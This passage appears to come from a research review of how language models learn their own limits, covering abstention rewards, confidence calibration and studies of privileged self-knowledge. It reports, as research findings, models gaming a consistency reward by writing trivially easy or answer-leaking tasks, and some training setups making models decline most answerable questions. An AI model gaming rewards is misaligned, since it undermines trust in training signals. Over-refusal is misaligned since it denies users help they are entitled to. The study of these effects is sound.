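*TruthRL* gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Suppose one of eight rollouts is right, five are wrong and two decline. The average reward is −0.5, so before any division by the spread of the rewards, the right answer has an advantage of +1.5, each wrong answer −0.5 and each refusal +0.5. Training makes declining more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. With a reward that treats refusals as errors, refusals and wrong answers would get the same advantage.

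The researchers trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and also tested them on three other datasets. The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents. The last two columns compare the answers that the three-valued reward removed with those that random refusals would have removed.

| Test | Right-or-wrong reward: right / wrong | Three-valued reward: right / wrong / declined | Wrong answers among those removed | If declining were random |
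|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 60.3% / 39.5% | 56.6% / 19.4% / 24.0% | 84% | 40% |
| NaturalQuestions | 59.5% / 40.5% | 53.7% / 24.9% / 21.4% | 73% | 41% |
| HotpotQA | 62.9% / 37.0% | 52.3% / 14.9% / 32.8% | 68% | 37% |
| MuSiQue | 26.1% / 73.7% | 15.0% / 15.9% / 69.1% | 84% | 74% |

The refusals were far from random on the first three datasets, so the model learned more than a general reluctance to answer. On MuSiQue, where questions need several steps, the refusals were closer to random, and the model gave up more than two fifths of its right answers. These percentages are approximate because they are net changes between two separately trained models. They also don't separate the model's own weaknesses from questions that are hard for any model. For example, the model declined 84.5% of one subset, but that subset was built from questions that almost no method could answer.

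As expected, the model declined more often when the reward for declining was higher. If that reward is a, the model should answer only when its pass rate p is above (1 + a)/2. With a at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the thresholds are 25%, 50% and 75%, and the model declined 15%, 24% and 34% of CRAG questions. Raising a from 0 to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong answers by 3.6. About 63% of the removed answers were right, which fits the theory, since the extra refusals should fall on questions with pass rates between 50% and 75%. The step from −0.5 to 0 fits less well, because only 13% of the removed answers were right, below the expected range of 25% to 50%.

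Grading errors also affect what a gate of this kind learns. When a simple rule-based checker replaced the language model that judged the answers, the trained model declined about 96% of questions. The checker probably rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, which made declining the better choice.

Labeling questions as unknown before training didn't help either. The researchers sampled 256 answers per question, marked the question as unknown if all were wrong, and rewarded refusals on those questions during training. Adding this to the three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones from 37.2 to 32.7 points. *TruthRL* attributes the drop to the model's knowledge changing during training while the labels stayed the same. Supervised training on such labels also transferred badly, with the Llama model declining 91% of GSM8K problems, compared with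 3% after training with the three-valued reward.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for declining during training, using the model's other rollouts on the same question as a sign of its confidence. This gave better abstention scores than a fixed three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable would happen by chance about 36% of the time, so it is uncertain whether the adjustment helps.

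### Rewarding consistent judgments

All the rewards so far depend on whether an answer is right. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) uses no answer key. The model writes tasks that it judges to be feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges eight separate times whether it could do each one. The reward for each task is the share of these eight judgments that agree with the majority.

Over 25 to 30 rounds, the agreement between the models' tasks and their later judgments rose from 34% to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39% to 48% for Qwen2.5-7B. On SelfAware, an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 56% to 63% for Llama and from 62% to 68% for Qwen.

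However, a model's judgments can be consistent without being accurate. If a model judges eight times out of eight that it can multiply twelve-digit numbers, it earns the full reward of 1, even if it always gets the product wrong. If it solves half of such problems and judges them feasible four times out of eight, it earns 0.5, the lowest possible reward, although its judgments match its record. Kale and Dhami also found that models made their judgments agree more often by writing tasks that were too simple or too complex, or that contained keywords that gave the answer away. The researchers filtered out tasks that mentioned images or video, for instance, because a text-only model can easily tell that it can't do them.

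The tests don't show that the models had learned their own limits. The first measures consistency again, and SelfAware's unanswerable questions are unanswerable for any model. To show it, the researchers would have to let the models attempt the tasks and compare the results with the models' judgments.

### Judging one's own confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) also train a model to match its own behavior, but they base the target on what it writes. The model's stated confidence should be high if it gives the same answer in nine samples out of ten, and low if its answers vary. They call this match between confidence and consistency *faithful calibration*.

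The method, RLMF, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and gives each sentence a confidence.
2. The procedure compares each confidence with the consistency of the model's sampled answers. F_gold is the share of sentences where the two are close.
3. The model predicts this share, which gives F_pred.
4. The accuracy of the prediction is Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)².
5. If the answer's faithfulness reward is above the group average, the procedure multiplies that part of the advantage by 1 + Z. Otherwise it leaves the advantage unchanged.

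Separate rewards for accuracy, ordinary calibration and format enter the advantage without this scaling.

Suppose an answer's faithfulness advantage is +0.20. A perfect self-judgment doubles it to 0.40. If the model predicts 0.9 and the true share is 0.5, Z is 0.84 and the advantage becomes 0.37, so even a large error reduces the advantage by only 8%. Part of any benefit could therefore come from giving extra weight to above-average answers, whatever the model predicts about them. A comparison with a constant multiplier would separate this effect from the effect of accurate self-judgment.

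Liu and colleagues trained on only 2,000 questions from PopQA, a trivia dataset, and used the model's own scores to choose them. The model answered the available questions, hedging where unsure, then scored from 0 to 100 how well its wording matched its internal confidence. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. Qwen3-8B reached a final faithfulness score of 0.83 with this selection, compared with 0.76 when trained on random examples and 0.72 when trained on the examples that the model handled worst.

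The score runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the average over ten datasets and two of the individual results. The datasets include trivia, maths and general knowledge.

| Model and training | Average of ten | PopQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| with RLMF | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
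| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| with RLMF | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

RLMF helped most with transfer. On PopQA, it added 0.10 to Qwen's score over ordinary reinforcement learning, but across all ten datasets it added 0.32. Liu and colleagues report results from the best settings found for each experiment, which may make the benefit look somewhat larger than it is. They also found that RLMF worked about equally well at low and high levels of internal confidence, which a uniform shift in stated confidence could not achieve. During training, the models also became better at predicting their own faithfulness.

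This is self-knowledge in a more literal sense than most of the results above, because the consistency of a model's samples is a fact about that model. But a model can repeat the same false answer in every sample, in which case high confidence is faithful to its samples even though the answer is wrong. When sampling consistency was used to predict correctness, Llama's Brier score was worse after RLMF (0.26) than after ordinary reinforcement learning (0.20), while Qwen's was better (0.19 against 0.26).

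### The cost in rewards

These methods differ greatly in how much they draw on an outside grader.

| Method | Training data | Outside information about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 20,000 questions × 32 rollouts = 640,000 | At most 1 bit per rollout |
| Damani and colleagues, maths | 15,000 problems × 32 rollouts = 480,000 | At most 1 bit per rollout |
| Shi and colleagues | 40,007 problems, 10% unanswerable | At most 1 bit per rollout |
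| Kale and Dhami | Up to about 3,600 tasks × 8 judgments | None |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,000 questions | None from the faithfulness reward; some from the accuracy reward |

The Brier reward can take many values, but the model chooses the confidence itself, so the only information the grader adds is whether the answer was right. In Kale and Dhami's method, eight judgments allow five possible rewards, so each reward carries at most 2.3 bits, all about how much the model agrees with itself.

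Storing a single overall confidence level to the nearest percentage point takes less than 7 bits, and measuring it to within one point takes about 9,000 graded answers. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA run used about 70 times as many, but the same rewards also raised accuracy by 22 points, so the total overstates how many answers the self-knowledge needed.

With a three-valued reward, an attempted answer provides at most one bit, and a refusal provides none because "I don't know" always earns the same score. Damani and colleagues warn that a model may therefore stop attempting difficult questions. If it declines one kind of question in every rollout, the rewards can't show that it has since become able to answer such questions.

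## What models learn about themselves from their own results

Most experiments on gates and stated confidence can't separate a model's self-knowledge from its knowledge of which questions are hard for models in general. Several studies from 2026 can, because they compare how well a model's accuracy can be predicted from its own predictions or activations and from other models' results or activations. Some studies also train the model on its own past accuracy, usually by giving it the correct figure to predict instead of a reward.

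### Separating the model from the task

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, studied 27 open and 6 proprietary models that answer questions about images. They sorted 12,855 questions into 13 kinds of task, such as counting objects, reading text and solving maths problems from a figure. Before a model answered any of them, they asked it what percentage of each kind it would get right, and they scored its predictions on the 11 kinds that ranked the models reliably. They used three controls:

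- *Other models' average accuracy.* This average contains nothing specific to the model, so a model that knows its own weaknesses should be able to predict its accuracy better than the average does.
- *Another model's results.* This is the control suggested earlier for gates, in which the model trains on another model's record instead of its own.
- *Partial correlation.* This measures whether a model's predictions follow its accuracy once shared difficulty has been removed from both.

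For the partial correlation, let y be the model's accuracy on a kind of task, p its prediction, and R the other models' average accuracy. Kim and Moon fit two straight lines across the kinds:

y = α + βR + e

p = α′ + β′R + d

The remainder e is positive where the model does better than expected from the other models' results, and d is positive where its prediction is higher than expected from those results. The partial correlation is the correlation between e and d. Predictions score zero if they follow only shared difficulty or are the same for every kind.

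The table shows five of the 11 kinds for one open model, GLM-4.6V-Flash.

| Kind of task | Accuracy: model / others | Remainder e | Prediction | Remainder d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding small details in large images | 76% / 66% | +8 | 82% | −4 |
| Reading text | 81% / 72% | +6 | 98% | +13 |
| Counting | 77% / 71% | +3 | 87% | +1 |
| Spatial relations | 88% / 86% | −4 | 80% | −3 |
| Visual maths | 52% / 57% | −5 | 82% | −6 |

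This model is unusually good at reading text and unusually bad at visual maths, and its predictions are in the right direction for both. However, it predicts that it is relatively weak at finding small details, which is its greatest relative strength. Across all 11 kinds of task, the partial correlation between its predictions and its results is +0.33.

Part of such a score could come from beliefs that all models hold, for example that they are good at reading text. Kim and Moon therefore recompute the score using other models' predictions about themselves. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence of self-knowledge.

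Across the open models, differences in difficulty between kinds of task account for 44% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in overall accuracy between models account for 36%. The remaining 20% comes from particular models being stronger or weaker at particular kinds of task.

### Following accuracy nearby and consistency farther away

Yax and colleagues trained ten open language models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without reasoning, so a model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the right option. An adapter and a linear probe learned to output that probability before the model answered. The test questions came from categories missing from the training data, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

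The models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.04 before training, while the probe's output correlated with it at 0.73 after training. Some of this increase may come from using a probe instead of a verbal statement, since probes can find a signal in untrained models too. The adapter left the model unable to answer questions, so a working system would need to run the model both with and without it.

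What the trained models had learned depended on the question. Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with accuracy and with *output consistency*, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 95% and splits the rest evenly. Its consistency is 0.82 whether or not that option is right, but its accuracy is 95% if the option is right and less than 2% if it is wrong.

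For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing, even though on many questions it almost always chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The arithmetic test was much closer to its training data. It consisted of easy multiplications, while the training set contained easy additions and harder multiplications. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions again tracked consistency. Across all the test questions, the predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more the further a question was from the nearest training questions.

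Yax and colleagues liken tracking consistency to first-person knowledge because the model reads a property of its own state. Tracking accuracy is more like what an outside observer learns by watching the model's results on familiar topics. But they didn't train any model on another model's accuracy. Different models may be consistent on the same questions, so the study doesn't show how much of either signal is specific to one model.

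Models also appear to need little training to learn the link to consistency. The correlation between consistency and the models' predictions peaks early in training and then stays stable. Accuracy on the training questions comes later and, for science and medicine, doesn't transfer to the test topics. The science run made eight passes through about 10,000 questions, so an early peak suggests that learning the link takes perhaps 10,000 questions or fewer, though this is only a rough estimate.

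Reading the prediction from the middle of the network reduced the overall correlation from 0.73 to 0.55. The predictions still tracked consistency, but on arithmetic they no longer tracked accuracy much better than consistency. So the consistency signal is present well before the model produces its answer probabilities. A gate that used this signal would catch inconsistent answers but miss mistakes the model makes confidently.

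### What models predict before they start

Kim and Moon's untrained models were poor at predicting their own results. The open models predicted an average accuracy of 84% but reached 72%. The strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted its overall accuracy almost exactly (86% against an actual 87%), but it predicted that it would do worst at finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%.

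Kim and Moon compared models' predictions in pairs to test whether models can predict which kinds of question are harder, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy. The open models' predictions identified the harder kind in 52% of cases, while the other models' average accuracy identified it in 94%. With different example questions in the prompt, the open models scored between 58% and 68%, so 52% may be somewhat low, but they always scored far below 94%.

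When Kim and Moon asked instead about "a typical vision-language model", the answers matched the kind that was harder for the model itself in 59% of cases. The models seem to have a little information about general difficulty that they don't use when asked about themselves.

The partial correlation averaged +0.12 for the models' own predictions and −0.01 for other models' predictions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to +0.26, so this is only weak evidence that untrained models' predictions reflect their own particular weaknesses.

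The models also misjudged how changes to the image would affect their accuracy. Of the 27 open models, 22 predicted almost the same counting accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for 1 to 3, though their actual accuracy fell as the number of objects grew. Most overestimated how much blurring would lower their accuracy, often predicting a drop to zero, even though guessing would still get some multiple-choice questions right.

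### Learning from a record and from training

A model can get information about its results from the prompt, without any change to its weights. Kim and Moon gave a model up to 15 earlier questions of the same kind, along with its answers and whether each was right. The average error in the model's predictions of its success rate fell from 22 points to 12. When the prompt included the answers but not whether they were right, the error fell only to 19, so most of the benefit came from the marks. Simply repeating the success rate on the earlier questions would have given an error of 9 points.

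The models also relied on records that weren't theirs. When Kim and Moon gave a model another model's record and presented it as its own, its prediction moved by 5.4 points for every 10 points of difference between the two records.

Kim and Moon then fine-tuned three models to predict their own accuracy. The training data covered 31 narrower kinds of task and 109 image conditions, such as different resolutions and amounts of blur. Each model trained on about 1,600 prompts at a time and was tested only on kinds left out of its training. For comparison, they also trained the same models to predict the accuracy of a different model with similar overall ability but different strengths.

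| Model | Trained on accuracy of | Average prediction minus accuracy | Correct choices between two unseen kinds | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | – | +15.6 points | 48% | +0.08 |
| | Itself | +2.3 | 53% | −0.49 |
| | GLM-4.6V-Flash | −7.5 | 61% | −0.31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | – | +12.8 | 57% | +0.12 |
| | Itself | −0.9 | 48% | −0.11 |
| | GLM-4.6V-Flash | −9.1 | 63% | −0.11 |
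| GLM-4.6V-Flash | – | +14.8 | 50% | −0.01 |
| | Itself | +0.2 | 68% | +0.36 |
| | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | +7.6 | 52% | +0.40 |

Before training, the models overestimated their accuracy on kinds of task they hadn't seen by 13 to 16 points. Training on their own accuracy brought their predictions to within about 2 points of the truth. Training on another model's accuracy moved their predictions toward that model's accuracy instead. Qwen and Gemma came to underestimate themselves after learning from the less accurate GLM, and GLM overestimated itself after learning from a more accurate Gemma model. This is good evidence that the correction came from the model's own results.

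The models did not learn which unseen kinds were hard for them. They chose correctly in 48% to 68% of pairs, while choosing by the other models' average accuracy would have been correct in 94% to 96%. On pairs where a model's own order was the reverse of that average order, they were right 39% to 63% of the time, which is around chance. GLM's partial correlation rose to +0.36 after training on its own results, but it reached +0.40 in the swapped control, where GLM trained on the results of a model with nearly opposite strengths, so the rise doesn't show self-knowledge.

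The low scores on pairs also show that training taught the models little about shared difficulty on unseen kinds of task. Each run included only 21 to 25 kinds, a small sample for learning what makes a kind hard. The estimates are imprecise too. For GLM, the difference in partial correlation between training on its own results and training on the other model's is −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to +0.39, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit from training on a model's own results.

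### Handing questions to a stronger system

Kim and Moon also tested whether the predictions would help decide which questions a model should hand to a stronger system first. They assume the stronger system answers every question correctly. The model starts with the kinds of questions it predicts it will do worst on. A score of 0 corresponds to a random order, 1 to ordering by the model's true accuracy, lowest first, and −1 to the reverse of that order.

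| Basis for the order | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-31B | GLM-4.6V-Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained predictions | 0.62 | 0.16 | −0.48 | 0.10 |
| After training on own accuracy | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| After training on another model's | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Other models' average accuracy | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Training made the predictions much more useful, but training on another model's accuracy produced most of the same improvement. On average, models did slightly better when trained on their own results, but almost all of that advantage came from GLM. Gemma did far better when trained on another model's results.

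In another test, the three models each had to choose the lowest image quality that would keep their loss of accuracy within a given limit. Training on their own accuracy losses moved their choices from 1.7 quality levels away from the best one to 1.0 away. Training on a different model's losses moved them to 1.2 away, and using the other models' average losses gave choices 0.7 away. In both tests, a developer who has other models' results would do better to use those than to ask the model.

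### A small map that is hard to learn

Learning a single overall level and learning a map of weaknesses differ in how many bits they take. The overall level takes less than 7 bits.

A map would record how far the model's accuracy on each kind differs from what its overall level and the difficulty of the kind suggest. Across Kim and Moon's open models, these differences have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, of which chance variation in the test questions would produce about 1.6 on its own. If the differences are roughly normal, recording one as precisely as the tests measure it takes about

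log2(6.5 / 1.6) ≈ 2 bits

The map takes about 20 bits for 11 kinds. That is more than the overall level takes but only a tenth of what TinyLoRA's 13 numbers can hold, so a lack of storage can't explain why the models failed to learn the map.

A more likely reason is that every result is evidence about the model's overall level, which applies unchanged to a new kind of task. But a result in counting is evidence about visual maths only if the model's weaknesses follow a pattern it can recognize.

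About half of the model-specific variation lies along a single direction, from tasks that depend on perception, such as counting, to tasks that depend on reasoning, such as visual maths. One bit is enough to specify whether a model leans towards perception or reasoning compared with other models. Before training, 14 of the 26 open models in the analysis identified their own leaning correctly, about as many as expected from guessing.

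Setting a gate correctly is also easier for kinds of task seen in training than for unseen kinds. In the earlier example, the learner tried all 32 kinds. Yax and colleagues found that predictions came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions themselves. Rewards might therefore set a gate correctly for each kind of task in the training data but give the model little guidance on other kinds.

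For most models, the specific part of the map is also less useful than the shared part. Ordering the kinds by other models' average accuracy already achieves 0.84 of the possible gain from handing off, which leaves 0.16 for what is specific to the model. The map matters more for unusual models. When Kim and Moon turned on reasoning for Qwen3.8-27B, its strengths changed so much that the other models' average identified its harder kind in only 51% of cases, down from 85%. The model's own predictions did slightly better (56%), but both figures are close to chance.

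### Information that appears during solving

A model produces information about its weaknesses once it starts to answer. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of the same kind without telling it whether its answers were right. They calculated the *answer probability* by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in each reply, then averaging over the five questions. For a two-token reply with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85.

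Across the 26 open models, the partial correlation between answer probability and accuracy averaged +0.26 (95% interval +0.18 to +0.34) and was positive for 23 models. The average for predictions made in advance was +0.12. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions had a correlation of −0.01, so the signal doesn't come from the questions themselves. Using all the questions of a kind instead of five raised the correlation to +0.36.

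Token probabilities are also available for two proprietary models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. With five questions, the answer probability scored +0.46 for Luna and +0.16 for Terra, while their stated predictions scored −0.03 for Luna and −0.45 for Terra.

This signal requires no bits from a grader, because the model produces it by answering. It resembles the output consistency that Yax and colleagues' models learned to follow, since both measure how strongly a model favors its own answer.

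Answer probability alone, however, is a poor guide to what to hand off. Ordering the kinds by it scored 0.11 with five questions and 0.22 with all of them, far below the 0.84 from other models' average accuracy. A good order depends mostly on shared difficulty, which the partial correlation leaves out. Adding the answer probability to the other models' results made almost no difference when Kim and Moon tried it for choosing image quality, though it might help in principle.

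Linear probes on three models' activations, taken before the model began to answer, found no more about that model's particular weaknesses than probes on other models' activations did. The probes had so few kinds of task to learn from that they could easily have missed a weak signal.

### The dispute over privileged access

Researchers disagree about whether a model can know anything about itself that an observer can't. Binder and colleagues made the main case that it can in *Looking Inward* (2025), where models fine-tuned to predict their own behavior predicted that behavior better than other models did. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues note that Binder and colleagues themselves reported that this advantage was often limited to simple settings and didn't consistently extend to unfamiliar tasks.

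That experiment tests whether a model can predict what it would do, whereas a gate requires a prediction of whether the model would be right. A model could predict its own answer perfectly and still fail to detect that the answer is wrong. The result is therefore compatible with Yax and colleagues' finding that models track their own consistency more readily than their accuracy.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) present some of the strongest evidence against models knowing how accurate they are. They asked 20 models whether they could answer particular questions from six sets, covering general knowledge, law, maths and scientific programming. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

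Moran and Whiting's main test compares models in pairs. If one model says it can solve a problem and another says it can't, the first should do better on that problem. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad maths.

Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge. If one model is much weaker than another and answers "no" more often, its answers will match the difference in results without any knowledge of particular questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the relation disappeared on every set except MATH.

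On MATH, the relation was strongest when one model had been trained to reason and the other hadn't. Pairs of two reasoning models showed no significant relation. Many of the reasoning models had worked through the problem before saying whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting don't count an answer reached this way as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it.

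This definition is stricter than necessary for deciding when to check or ask for help. A gate can act after an attempt as well as before one, and Kim and Moon found the clearest model-specific signal during the attempt. Moran and Whiting's results are evidence against relying on judgments a model states before an attempt, but they don't show that the model lacks usable information once it has started.

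Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using either the target's own activations or those of another model reading the same question. On full test sets, the target's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so the other model's chance of success was a good substitute for the target's.

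They therefore tested the same probes only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. On factual questions, the target's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% for all three main models. This advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it depends on whether the model retrieves a fact from memory. On maths, there was still no advantage.

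The factual result is the best evidence here that a model has privileged information about whether it is right, but the effect is small. When Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the AUROC advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 on two of the three factual datasets. Judging by their figures, even the probe on the target's own activations scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

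The test may also put the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If that probe relies partly on signs that the other model will succeed, those signs favor the wrong prediction whenever one model succeeds and the other fails. This could make the advantage look larger than it is, but it would also mean that the other model's activations contain information specific to that model.

The subjects plausibly differ because the facts a model can recall depend on what it happened to learn in pretraining, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem's structure. Self-knowledge should therefore help a model more in deciding when to look up a fact than in deciding when to check a calculation.

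### Exact targets and sparse rewards

Kim and Moon, like Yax and colleagues, gave their models the correct figure to predict, which is far more informative than a yes-or-no reward. If a model's true pass rate on a question is one half, estimating it to within 5 percentage points from yes-or-no rewards takes about 380 attempts. Yax and colleagues' models received the exact probability for every training question. If targets this precise don't teach a model its weaknesses on kinds of questions it hasn't seen, the same number of yes-or-no rewards is unlikely to.

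However, a training method that uses less information can still work better. Kim and Moon cite research by Park and colleagues in which evolution strategies were better than supervised fine-tuning at teaching models to judge whether they knew an answer. Evolution strategies make random changes to the weights and favor those that score well, so the scores are their only training signal. Kim and Moon suggest that other training methods might also do better than theirs.

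A reward for a whole rollout can reinforce any step that led to a better result, whereas a supervised target trains the model to output a number. For example, a rewarded model could learn to recheck an answer whenever it assigns that answer a low probability, without estimating its own accuracy.

### Signals that a model can use but not state

Studies of stated predictions may miss self-knowledge that appears only in decisions. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids self-reports and, like research on animals, tests whether models can use knowledge of their internal states strategically. The tests gave increasing evidence that frontier models released since early 2024 can use their confidence in an answer and anticipate what they would say. The models' token probabilities also suggested an internal signal that could support these abilities. The abilities were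 limited in resolution and depended on context, roughly as a coarse self-model would predict.

Moran and Whiting found that the text a model writes can also contain more information about whether it will succeed than its final judgment does. They fitted a simple classifier to features of a model's reasoning about whether it could answer, such as the number of hedging words and the length of the text. On legal questions, the classifier predicted Gemini Flash's success with an AUROC of 0.79, while the model's own yes-or-no judgments, averaged over 20 samples, scored 0.47. The comparison favors the classifier because it had learned from graded answers. The classifier did about as well as the model's judgments, or better, on three of the six sets.

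Kim and Moon found the same gap between the signal a model has and the confidence it states. They asked models right after an answer how likely that answer was to be correct. The stated confidence had a partial correlation of only +0.13, half that of the answer probability.

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B to state its accuracy after seeing five of its own ungraded answers. When image quality varied, its predictions matched its particular weaknesses better than they did after training on other models' accuracy. But a different model trained to read the same answers did about as well. When the kind of task varied, neither model showed this effect.

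A model may be able to benefit from the signal without putting it into words. Kumar and colleagues used rewards to train a model that learned to leave most of its right answers unchanged without ever having to state how confident it was.
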